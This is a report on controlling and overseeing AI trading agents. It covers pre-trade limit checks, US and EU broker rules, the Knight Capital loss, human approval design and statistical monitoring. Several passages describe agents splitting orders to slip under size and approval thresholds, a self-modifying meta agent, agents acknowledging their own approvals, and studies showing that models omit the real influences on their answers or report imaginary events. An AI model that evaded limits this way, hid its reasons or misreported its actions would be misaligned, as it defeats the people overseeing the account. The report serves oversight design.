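A correctly coded check can still approve a forbidden order if its data is wrong. Suppose the stock in the invented account jumps from $200 to $220, but the check still uses the old price and approves an order for 4,000 shares. The account then holds 25,000 shares worth $5.5 million, or about 5.5% of its new value of $100.42 million. At the current price, the limit left room for only about 1,800 more shares. The check should reject any order if its price data is more than a few seconds old. It should also value a purchase at the highest price the order allows, since the price can rise between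 the check and the trade.

Unfilled orders cause more varied errors. Each case in the table starts from the same 4.2% holding.

| Error | What the check does | True position |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores an unfilled order to buy 0.8% | Calculates 5.0% and approves another 0.8% | 5.8% if both orders fill |
| It counts a filled order for 0.4% as still open | Calculates 5.0% and blocks all further purchases | 4.6%, with room for 0.4% |
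| It treats an unfilled sale of 1% as complete | Calculates 4.7% and approves a purchase of 1.5% | 5.7% if only the purchase fills |
| It examines two orders for 0.8% at the same moment | Calculates 5.0% for each and approves both | 5.8% |

To avoid these errors, the check can calculate the worst case for each limit. For a long position, it adds the unfilled part of every buy order to the holding and subtracts sales only once they happen. It must also reserve room under the limits for each order it approves before evaluating the next one.

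An agent can get around a limit on order size by splitting its orders, even if nobody designed it to. Fifteen purchases of $100,000 would each pass a $500,000 cap on single orders. A check on the total position would approve the first eight, which use up the 0.8% left under the position limit, and block the rest. If the agent spread the orders among three brokers, no broker would see the total, so the manager has to run this check.

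*TradeGauntlet* (2026) compares two gates. One limits each order to twice a reference measure of market depth, meaning the quantity available to trade. The other also counts the agent's existing orders on the same side of the market. Both cap the worst-case position, but only the second also prevents many medium-sized orders from together becoming too large for the market. The second gate runs only when the agent submits something new, so it does not recheck waiting orders if other traders withdraw. The manager of a real account should recheck waiting orders whenever prices or market depth change substantially, and cancel those that no longer fit.

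### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers control the orders that they let into the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, applies it to brokers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that lend this access to customers. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out in *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, their controls must be reasonably designed to:

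- reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- reject orders with the wrong price or size, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates
- block orders that break legal requirements or involve securities that the customer may not trade
- limit access to authorised people and accounts, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades

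The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so neither a manager nor its agent can edit the broker's thresholds. The broker may pass specific legal checks to a customer that is a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them.

The rule does not require the broker to enforce a mandate, because it defines "regulatory requirements" as securities laws and the rules of self-regulatory bodies such as exchanges, which excludes private contracts. But it does encourage finer thresholds by sector or security "where appropriate", so the hypothetical allocator could ask the broker to refuse any purchase of more than $5 million in one stock in a day. This is a crude backstop, because the broker does not know what the account already holds, but it would work even if all the manager's software failed.

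The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), or RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, so it may bind the manager as well as the broker, depending on the manager's licence. Article 15 requires limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated person turns it back on.

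Under RTS 6, a firm may also submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. This procedure is sensible for a manager's internal limits, but overriding a hard limit in a mandate should also require the allocator's consent, because the limit is part of the contract.

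A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must run its own separate checks on their orders, and only the broker may set or change the limits. Firms must also reconcile their trading logs with information from brokers and other partners, in real time if it arrives in real time. The European Commission requires them to test once a year whether their controls can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

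### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Rule 15c3-5 had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order system. The system was conventional software, not an AI agent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

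1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter told it to stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
2. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, SMARS. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.
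3. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
4. After the opening, customers' orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders that the customers had already had filled.
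5. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted long positions and $3.15 billion of short ones. It lost more than $460 million, and later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

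Knight had a gross limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software linked that limit to the order router. The positions ended up at $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, too fast for a person to react.

Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen could not block orders. It did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Knight also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders. The firm's position limits for some trading groups also did not count unfilled orders.

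Most of Knight's error checks came before orders reached SMARS, its order router, but the failure happened inside the router. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The manager of the invented account needs the same comparison. If the first check approves an $800,000 purchase and the execution software then splits the order into pieces, a second check on the orders leaving that software has to stop the pieces from totaling more than $800,000.

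Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used weekend test data to produce live price quotes on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems might send bad orders for different reasons, and it had no means of detecting stale data. Its compliance reviews mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. An allocator reviewing a manager should also choose a component, such as the order router, and ask what would stop bad orders if it failed.

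### Limits written into blockchain accounts

In decentralised finance, an agent can trade from a blockchain account without a broker or custodian. The account can be a program with its own limits, and the blockchain will not carry out a transfer that breaks them. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes this as a meeting of adaptive agents that reason under uncertainty and ledgers that execute formal rules.

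Suppose the invented mandate also allowed the agent to trade $1 million of crypto-assets from such an account. The account's program might permit transfers of up to 50,000 digital dollars a day, and only to one exchange. If the agent tried to send 60,000, the transfer would fail. The manager could skip a check in its own software, but it could skip this one only if it had the power to change the program.

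Whoever holds an administrator's key can usually change the limits. The agent should have a separate key that can trade but cannot change them. The allocator could require both its own signature and the manager's for any change, and a two-day delay before the change takes effect. A program that nobody can change would be safer against tampering, but nobody could correct a mistake in it.

The program that enforces these limits can use only information on the blockchain. It has no data on the $4.2 million of shares at the custodian, so it cannot enforce a limit across the whole account. To enforce a percentage limit on crypto-assets alone, it needs prices, which often come from an outside service called an oracle. A stale or manipulated price would make the program's check unreliable, just as it would a manager's check.

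The program also does not check whether a trade is a good one. The agent could exchange 50,000 digital dollars for a nearly worthless token on the permitted exchange every day, and empty the account in 20 days without breaking either limit. A list of permitted tokens and a minimum acceptable price would help, although the minimum price again depends on the oracle. Gong points out that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a signed blockchain transaction changes who owns what. Speed makes bad trades more costly, because no custodian has a day to question the trade between the signal and the transaction.

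A blockchain can instead serve only as a record. Kurz and Magg (2025), in *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance*, propose a shared ledger that stores each decision to allow or block an agent's action, in a form that reveals later tampering. The ledger does not settle trades. Under their proposal, sensitive actions such as placing an order need approval from two parties. An allocator with an ordinary brokerage account could use such a ledger to verify which check approved the $800,000 purchase and when. The manager's own software would still have to block the other $700,000.

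## Deciding which actions need human approval

Ordinary software can block an order that breaks a coded limit, but it cannot judge whether a permitted order is sensible, as a person sometimes can. An approval requirement is a rule that a named person must agree before a given kind of action takes effect. If the allocator and manager require too few approvals, the agent can make bad trades within its limits, but if they require too many, reviewers won't be able to check each one carefully.

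### Five designs

The table gives a workable version of each common design.

| What needs approval | Who approves | What the approver should see | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trade | The manager's investment staff | The order, the evidence for it and the position it would create | The order expires |
| Trades above a size or risk threshold | The manager's investment or risk staff | The same, plus the agent's other recent orders in that stock | The order expires, while smaller ones continue |
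| Exceptions only | The manager's risk or compliance staff | The rule that flagged the order and the data behind it | The order stays blocked |
| The periodic target portfolio | The manager's investment committee, or the allocator's if the agent allocates the whole portfolio | Old and new weights, main risks, missed soft targets and objections | The previous target stays in force |
| Changes to the agent | The manager's risk staff, and the allocator for material changes | The exact change, the reason for it, and test results before and after | The old version keeps running |

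The manager approves individual trades in all of these designs because few allocators have the staff to do it. An allocator that approved trades one by one might also find it harder to blame the manager for a loss.

An agent can get around a size threshold by splitting its trades, just as it can with a cap on single orders. If the hypothetical $100 million account required approval for any order above $500,000, the agent could buy $400,000 of a stock every day for ten days and build a 4% position without approval. The threshold should therefore apply to the agent's total purchases of a stock over several days. It should also account for risk, since $500,000 of a stock with 60% volatility is about as risky on its own as $2 million of a stock with 15% volatility.

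Requiring human approval only for exceptions leaves people the fewest decisions, but something has to recognise the exceptions. If the agent decides when to ask, it will not ask about the errors it makes confidently. Software with fixed rules should instead flag events such as the first trade in a new stock, a price that differs between two data sources, or a purchase several times larger than usual. These rules will still let through bad trades that look ordinary.

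When people approve a target portfolio, one decision can cover weeks of trading. In the experimental system of Ang and colleagues, the committee receives a memo with the recommended allocation, the largest positions, the changes since the last review and the main risks. It also gives a quarterly rebalancing plan and the drift in weights that would trigger trades sooner. Approving a target suits an agent that allocates among asset classes, but an agent that trades on each day's news has no stable target for people to approve.

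Because repeating the same run can give a different result, the committee should also ask how much the target would change if the agents ran again. The March 2026 run put 8.9% of the portfolio in large US companies. If four more runs gave figures between 5% and 13%, the committee would know not to attach much meaning to the 8.9%.

### How turnover limits the choice

Poesis can have people approve every trade in its AI Clarity strategy because the strategy trades infrequently. It holds 80 to 100 stocks for about three years each, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis's AI-Run Equity Strategy*. With 90 stocks, it would replace about 30 a year, making 30 sales and 30 purchases. If the team spent two hours reviewing each of these 60 trades, it would need only about 120 hours a year. Resizing existing positions and shorting indexes would add more trades to review.

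Reviewing 120 proposed trades a day at five minutes each takes ten hours, but the US stock market is open for only six and a half. If the agent's proposals arrive evenly, one reviewer can handle 78 by the close and will have 42 left. A trade proposed in the last minute would be reviewed about three and a half hours after the market closed.

Two reviewers could keep up on an average day. But proposals tend to arrive together, after an economic announcement or a sharp fall in prices, so the queue would be longest when delay mattered most. The reviewers could cut the time per trade to one minute, but then they could do little more than check that the order looked normal, which software can do better.

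A manager that advertises human approval should state how many trades each reviewer handles per day. If one person approves 120 trades a day alongside other work, the approval provides little protection.

### How often reviewers are right

Suppose the agent in the invented account makes 120 trades on each of 252 trading days, or 30,240 a year. Of these, 60 are bad, meaning that an expert with plenty of time would have rejected them, whether or not they lost money. A reviewer catches 80% of the bad trades and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. The reviewer therefore stops 48 bad trades and lets the other 12 through, but also rejects about 604 good ones, so only about 7% of the rejections are correct.

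The reviewer in this example is quite accurate, but most of the rejections are wrong because good trades outnumber bad ones by about 500 to one. The table compares this reviewer with two alternatives, again using invented figures.

| Review process | Bad trades stopped | Good trades rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 48 | 604 | 7% |
| One inattentive reviewer, who catches 20% of bad trades and wrongly rejects 0.2% of good ones | 12 | 60 | 17% |
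| A second careful reviewer rechecks the first one's rejections | 38 | 12 | 76% |

A larger share of the inattentive reviewer's rejections are justified, even though that reviewer stops only a quarter as many bad trades. A manager who judged reviewers by that share would reward them for approving almost everything.

Rechecking rejections takes little work, since the second reviewer sees fewer than three trades a day. It saves nearly all of the good trades but lets ten more bad ones through. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if they both read the same explanation from the agent.

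The allocator can also estimate whether the reviews are worth their cost. If the average trade is $100,000 and a good one earns an expected $100, rejecting 604 good trades costs about $60,000 a year. The 2,520 hours of review, at $150 an hour, cost another $378,000. The total comes to about $9,100 for each of the 48 bad trades stopped. The reviews pay for themselves only if those trades would have lost more than 9% on average, which is a large loss for a small position that the agent can sell the next day.

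The result is different for a portfolio like AI Clarity's. In a $100 million account with 90 equal positions, each position is worth about $1.1 million, and 120 hours of review cost $18,000 a year. A bad purchase that lost 9% would cost $100,000. If reviewers catch 80% of such purchases, the reviews break even with one bad purchase every four and a half years. This calculation ignores the roughly one good trade a year that reviewers would wrongly reject.

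People could review only the largest trades in the fast-trading account. If six of the 120 daily trades exceed the threshold, a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in two hours.

### Why reviewers stop looking closely

All these figures assume that the reviewer stays alert. With 60 bad trades a year, the reviewer would see one about every four days, among some 500 good ones, and could easily start approving everything. Ang and colleagues call this danger "automation surprise", citing work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) on operators who lose track of a situation while monitoring an automated system.

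In experiments outside finance, people have deferred to automated advice. In a simulated flight task (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid didn't flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one.

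Neither experiment involved trading or current AI agents, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the account may be more careful. But the recruiters' results suggest that reviews could become less reliable as an agent improves, because its errors become rarer and its explanations more convincing.

A manager can measure how many bad trades a reviewer catches by adding fake ones to the queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 fake trades, the true catch rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. The fakes also make bad trades less rare, which may help the reviewer stay alert. The software must block any fake trade that the reviewer approves.

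A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation will tend to judge how persuasive it is rather than whether the trade is sensible. The approval screen should therefore first show figures calculated by ordinary software, such as the position after the trade and its effect on net exposure, with links to the original news or company filing. The reviewer could also record a view of the stock before seeing the agent's reasons, although this takes too long for 120 trades a day.

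Committees can become complacent as well. Ang and colleagues propose that the committee record its response to each missed soft target, but a committee could write "noted" beside both of the March run's misses without thinking about either. A better form would require the committee to state whether it accepts the miss, why, and how large a miss it would have rejected. If a committee accepts 20 misses in a row, the target is probably wrong or the committee is not really reviewing the misses.

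### Approving changes to the agent

There are far fewer changes to an agent than trades for a person to review, and one bad change can affect every later trade. In the experimental system, a "meta agent" makes such changes. After each rebalancing period, it compares the other agents' past estimates with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for systematic errors, and tests possible improvements before rewriting anything. For instance, it might make an agent lower its return forecasts further when shares are expensive relative to their past earnings.

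Changes below the system's materiality threshold need no approval. For every change, the system logs the evidence, the reasoning and the exact modification. Ang and colleagues suggest that the committee could also discuss and ratify the changes.

The main weakness of such a threshold is that small changes add up. Suppose the invented account treats a change as material if it moves the agent's average cash holding by more than two percentage points in the agreed test cases. If each version is compared only with the one before it, ten successive half-point increases would raise cash from 5% to 10% without anyone's approval. The manager should therefore compare each new version with the last one that a person approved, so that the fifth increase would require approval. The meta agent should not run the comparison, because it could misjudge its own work.

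The approver should give little weight to a claim that a change improves returns. A three-year window contains only 12 quarters, and Ang and colleagues accept that it will take time to learn whether the meta agent's modifications help. The approver can much more easily check how the change affects the agent's behaviour, such as its turnover, position sizes and cash holdings. If a new version misbehaves, staff should be able to restore the last approved version without waiting for a committee.

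The approval rules need the same protection. A post on the CFA Institute's blog warns of "governance drift", in which a firm gradually gives a system more autonomy without strengthening oversight. For example, a firm might widen parameters to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. A manager whose staff are tired of reviewing trades might raise the approval threshold from $500,000 to $1 million without any change to the agent's code. The post argues that no single team should be able to increase autonomy quietly, and cites the unsupervised model changes at Two Sigma as a case of drift. The allocator should require its own written consent for any change that reduces the number of actions a person reviews.

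### What retail brokerages let customers approve

Several brokerages now let ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Neil McDonald, US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported that FINRA, which regulates US brokers, has warned that agents could act without human approval. Whether an agent can do so depends on the broker, and sometimes on the product.

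Webull's hosted service has the clearest approval requirement. An agent can prepare trades in stocks, options, futures or cryptocurrencies, but the customer must confirm each one in Webull's app or desktop program. The customer also chooses which accounts the agent can access. The requirement covers only trading, and Webull lists no confirmation step for when the agent publishes a post under the customer's name tagged with a stock's symbol. An institution should also check what its own agent can do besides trade.

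Webull also offers a version that customers run on their own computers. Its Singapore documentation lists default caps of $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, and customers can restrict the agent to a list of symbols or to reading data. The audit log is off by default, so customers who want to check the agent's past actions need to switch it on first.

According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, an agent's instructions "never become orders automatically". The customer reviews and submits them in a separate tab on the broker's platform, but a newer option lets qualified clients hand that step to the agent.

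Robinhood's arrangements vary more. Customers can build an agent in its app or connect one from outside, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* promises trade approvals by default. But Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Finder, a comparison site, reports that Robinhood is still rolling out trade approvals. When the service launched in May, Robinhood (2026) let customers require approval of every credit card purchase by an agent, but offered trade previews only "when appropriate".

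Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating an order, which returns warnings, and for placing one. An agent might therefore skip the simulation unless something else forces it to run. Robinhood's strongest protection is probably the dedicated account. The agent can read positions and history across all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one, so the customer decides how much money to put at risk. Robinhood also notifies customers of every trade, which helps with monitoring but is not an approval, because the trade has already happened.

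Public asks for approval once, when the customer activates a set of recurring instructions that it calls an agent. These can include money transfers as well as trades. Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* says that after activation, Public does not alert the customer or wait for confirmation before a transaction, and that nobody can reverse an executed transaction. Public's *Agents* explains that the approved plan runs the same way every time, which makes the single approval less worrying. AI helps write the plan but does not depart from it afterwards, so the product is closer to a conventional trading program than to the agents that institutions are using. The customer still has to notice if the AI has misunderstood the original request.

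An approval step may not involve a person, as with the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken's software for agents. The software leaves trading off by default. If the customer turns it on, each order, withdrawal or transfer requires an acknowledgement, but the agent supplies it. A person approves the action only if the AI application running the agent also requires human approval. The acknowledgement may prevent some accidental calls, but an agent that has wrongly decided to buy can still acknowledge the purchase.

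An allocator can use the same distinction when inspecting a manager's system. The approver should confirm the trade through a separate program, with a login that the agent cannot use. If the agent can send messages from the approver's email account, an emailed approval doesn't prove that the approver agreed to the trade.

Customers may not want to approve trades even when they can. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor who automated an options strategy, told the Journal that it was "nice to make money without having to lift a finger". A customer who feels that way will probably turn approvals off or tap "yes" without reading. Professional reviewers are paid to read the requests, but they may also resent a system that interrupts them all day.

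### Delay, silence and falling markets

The cost of waiting for approval depends mostly on how quickly the agent's information loses value. If an agent forecasts that a stock will beat the market by 3% a year, waiting a day to buy $1 million of it costs about $120 in expected profit. If another agent forecasts a 0.3% gain from a news story, and half of that gain disappears within 30 minutes, a half-hour delay to the same order costs $1,500. Requiring approval for every trade therefore costs little for a strategy like AI Clarity but may ruin a strategy based on news.

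The price also moves at random during the wait. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, a typical move over 30 minutes is about 0.55%, or $5,500 on a $1 million order. These moves roughly cancel out over many orders, but any one of them can make an approval out of date. An approval should cover a stated price range and expire after a set time. The pre-trade check should run again after approval, because the account's other holdings may have changed during the wait.

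Letting an order expire when the approver doesn't respond is safe if the order would increase risk, but it can be expensive if the order would reduce risk in a falling market. Suppose the invented account has net exposure of 60%, and the agent proposes selling $20 million of shares to cut it to 40% while the approver is on a plane. If the shares fall 4% over the next two hours, the delay costs $800,000.

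The delay could also save money. In April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US stocks fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. An agent that sold $20 million of shares at the bottom would have lost about $200,000, and a person who took five minutes to check the news before approving the sale would have prevented the loss. An allocator cannot know whether prices will recover quickly, but it can limit how much the agent may sell before someone checks.

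If an agent can sell without approval but needs permission to buy, the account will tend to build up cash whenever the approvers are slow. In Wang's replay of 2020, agents that needed no approval were already slow to buy again after the crash, and requiring approval for purchases could have delayed them further. Whoever reviews a large sale should also decide what would justify buying back and set a date to consider it.

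The exemption also needs a precise definition, because a sale does not always reduce risk. Selling the long half of a hedged pair, for example, leaves an unhedged short position. Buying back a short position lowers gross exposure but raises net exposure. The manager could exempt an order only if independent software calculates that the order would lower the whole account's expected volatility without breaking any limit.

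For the invented account, the allocator and manager could agree on these rules:

1. The agent may cut net exposure by up to 10 percentage points a day without approval, if the cuts meet the volatility test. It must notify the approver at once.
2. Further cuts wait 15 minutes for the approver and then go to a named deputy. If neither answers within another 15 minutes, the agent may cut another 10 points that day, but no more.
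3. Purchases and new short positions that total more than $500,000 in one stock over five days need approval, and expire after 30 minutes or a 1% price move.
4. A changed version of the agent that fails the materiality test cannot trade until the manager's risk staff and the allocator have both approved it.

In the earlier example, the agent could sell $10 million of shares immediately and the other $10 million after half an hour, even with the approver on a plane and the deputy asleep. If the shares fell steadily by 4% over two hours, the delay would cost about $100,000 instead of $800,000. If the news were false and someone noticed within half an hour, the agent would have sold only half as much. The rules also limit the damage from a mistaken sale, because the agent can cut net exposure by at most 20 points in a day without an answer.

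## Monitoring a funded agent and stopping it

Approvals cover only the actions that the allocator and manager chose in advance to review. The agent takes all other actions unsupervised, so the allocator needs regular information that would reveal a problem, and a way to stop the agent if one appears.

### What the allocator should receive

Large asset owners monitor human managers' excess returns, information ratios, style, holdings, and changes in staff or process, according to interviews in Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025). They need to monitor more things when the manager is an AI agent.

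| Report | Source and frequency | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings, cash and trades | Custodian, daily | If they differ from the manager's records, a missed trade, stale data or a false report |
| Use of each limit | Administrator or independent risk firm, daily | The agent is taking more risk or treating limits as targets |
| Breaches, with their size and length | Manager, the same day; the risk firm keeps its own list | The pre-trade check or its data is faulty |
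| Rejected and reduced orders | Manager's order log, weekly | The agent has misread the mandate or its own holdings |
| Overrides by staff | Manager, weekly | Staff distrust the agent or are making its decisions |
| Failed tool calls and missing data | Manager, weekly | The agent is trading on incomplete information |
| Changes to the model, prompts, tools, data or stored memory | Manager, before they take effect | The agent's past record may no longer apply |

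The custodian has to send a record of the holdings directly to the allocator, who can compare it with the agent's reports. Bernard Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself and sent out statements of trades that had never happened, and most clients had no independent record to check the statements against. The comparison also catches unintentional errors, which are more likely with an agent.

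Tracking how much of each limit an agent uses can reveal a change in its behavior long before any breach. Suppose the largest position in the hypothetical $100 million account averages 4.1% of the account in spring and 4.9% in summer, without ever exceeding the 5% limit. The agent has complied throughout, but it is now operating much closer to the limit.

The manager can best interpret rejected orders as a share of all orders. A rise from 1% to 5% suggests something is wrong with the agent or its data, even though the order check blocked every bad order. A fall to zero could mean the agent has improved or someone has switched off the check. The manager can test whether the check still works by submitting a forbidden order each month, with a block at the broker to stop the order if the check fails.

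Frequent overrides make an agent's record harder to interpret. If staff cancelled 40 of the agent's purchases last quarter and those stocks then fell, part of the account's return came from the staff's decisions. The allocator needs both the original and final orders to work out how much.

Someone who monitors only an agent's returns can miss problems with its tool use. In one part of the month-long test by Zhao and colleagues, agents had to find and use tools from a large collection. A third of Grok 4.20's tool calls were invalid, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.4's, yet Grok earned the highest return in that part of the test.

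### Detecting lost skill from returns

An agent can lose its skill, perhaps because other traders have found the same signal, while every report still looks normal. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, can be used to check the agent's returns for such a loss. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a way to detect small declines in a repeating process such as an assembly line. Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003) adapted it to monitor investment managers, and Advisor Perspectives' *Three Approaches to Finding Active Manager Skill* (2021) traces this use to IBM's pension fund.

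Each month, the allocator divides the account's excess return by its monthly tracking error to get that month's information ratio, IR*ₙ*. It then updates a running score, *L*, which starts at zero:

*Lₙ* = max(0, *Lₙ*₋₁ − IR*ₙ* + (IR_good + IR_bad) ÷ 2)

The two fixed values are the monthly information ratios (IRs) of a manager worth keeping and one worth dropping. Uthaisaad's R code, *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Management*, uses yearly IRs of 0.5 and 0, which make the last term 0.25 ÷ √12, or 0.072. The score rises after a bad month and falls after a good one. It cannot go below zero, so years of success cannot offset a later decline. A score above 6.66 triggers an alarm.

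Here are four months for the invented account, with a tracking error of 6% a year, or 1.73% a month:

| Month | Excess return | Monthly IR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2 | +0.5% | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −2.0% | −1.15 | 1.66 |
| 4 | +3.5% | 2.02 | 0 |

With these settings, CUSUM takes an average of 41 months to detect a fall in the IR from 0.5 to 0, compared with 16 years for the ordinary *t*-test. It is faster partly because it allows more false alarms, averaging one every 84 months for a manager who is still skilled. An allocator with 20 skilled managers would get about three false alarms a year.

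The average also doesn't show how the false alarms are spread over time. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* (Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre, 2018) criticises the usual practice of choosing a threshold by this average alone. A method that gave half its false alarms after 4 months and half after 164 would also average 84 months, but few allocators would want to use it.

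A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Morgan Stanley Investment Management sets the threshold at −ln(*α*) ÷ (IR_good − IR_bad), where *α* is the tolerated risk of a false alarm. For the same two IRs and an *α* of 5%, the threshold would be about 21, and the average detection time would be nearly 18 years by a standard approximation.

Even with the lower threshold, large losses can build up before the alarm sounds. If the hypothetical account trailed its benchmark by 0.5% every month, the alarm would sound in the nineteenth month, after a total shortfall of about 9.5%. At 2% a month, it would sound in the sixth month, after a shortfall of about 12%.

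An alarm also does not prove that a manager should be dropped. Morgan Stanley Investment Management applied its version of the alarm to funds with above-median records, using data from 1993 to 2020, and counted an alarm as correct if the manager's performance did not improve over the next three years. Only 52.8% of alarms were correct. Adding tests that compared each manager with close peers raised the accuracy of keep-or-drop decisions to 59.5%. The firm says no independent party has tested its approach. Agents also have few peers with records long enough to compare.

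CUSUM has another weakness with agents, because few will run on the same model for 41 months. If the score restarts whenever the model changes, a manager can erase a bad run with a minor upgrade. If it never restarts, the new model's score includes the old one's failures. The allocator can keep two scores, one for the current version and one for the whole account, and use the second to judge the manager.

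### Why behaviour reveals a change sooner

A fall in the information ratio (IR) from 0.5 to 0 lowers the average monthly result by only 0.14 standard deviations, so it takes years to detect. Changes in the agent's behaviour are often much larger relative to its normal variation, and the allocator can measure them every day.

Suppose the invented account's agent trades an average of $5 million of stock a day, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and a change to its model raises the average to $7 million, a shift of two standard deviations. A CUSUM on daily trading, tuned to that shift and with an alarm threshold of 4 standard deviations, would detect it in about five trading days. False alarms would be decades apart if the daily amounts were independent and normally distributed, but in practice they will be more frequent because trading rises for days at a time after major news. The allocator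 can reduce them by comparing the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour in similar markets. The same method works for the number of holdings, the largest position and how much of each limit the agent uses.

Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of models by tool use, like the ranking by compliance, was more stable than the ranking by return. Pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the ranking by return but never in the ranking by tool use. With teams of agents, there were 29 swaps by return and 2 by tool use. But as Grok's result shows, a stable measure is not necessarily useful for forecasting returns.

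Some evidence suggests that turnover matters for human managers. In Cass Business School research on more than 2,100 US mutual funds from 2000 to 2017, described by Opalesque, funds with high turnover or large inflows tended to trail their benchmarks in later years. The research compared different funds, so it does not show that a sudden rise in one fund's turnover means its manager has lost skill.

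A change in behaviour doesn't show that the agent has become worse, so the sensible first response is to ask the manager for the cause and rerun the agreed test cases. CUSUM is better reserved for detecting when an agent behaves exactly as before but no longer makes money.

### What an agent's written reasons can prove

A reviewer looking for the cause of a change in behaviour can read the agent's own explanations quickly and spot a wrong figure, an outdated fact or a misunderstood rule. But these explanations are weak evidence of what caused a trade.

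Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. An investment agent influenced by a rumour could similarly leave it out of its written reasoning and discuss only profit margins.

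The problem also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Better models may contradict themselves less, but the hint experiment shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still omit an important influence.

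An agent's explanation of a trade can also rest on false data, as DeepSeek-V3.2's report of an imaginary breach did. Xia and colleagues argue that faithful explanations require structured decision logs and reasoning tied to the data the agent observed. For a purchase based on a company's results, such a log would identify the filing, the time the agent received it, the figure it used and the resulting change in the target position. Ordinary software could then confirm that the filing arrived before the order and contained that figure, but not that the figure caused the purchase.

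To test whether the filing led the agent to buy the stock, the manager can remove it and rerun the decision. If the agent buys in 18 of 20 runs with the filing and in 4 of 20 without it, the filing clearly mattered. If it still buys in 17 of 20 runs without the filing, the stated reason was probably not decisive. That reason may still have been sincere, since the agent could have had two good reasons, either of which was enough. The allocator could ask for this test on a few large or unusual trades each quarter, because running it on every trade would be expensive.

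### Change control and the Two Sigma case

The retesting clause described earlier works only if someone notices that the agent has changed. A manager can pin the model, as Ang and colleagues do, by requesting one dated version instead of whatever the provider currently offers. As evidence that models drift, they cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

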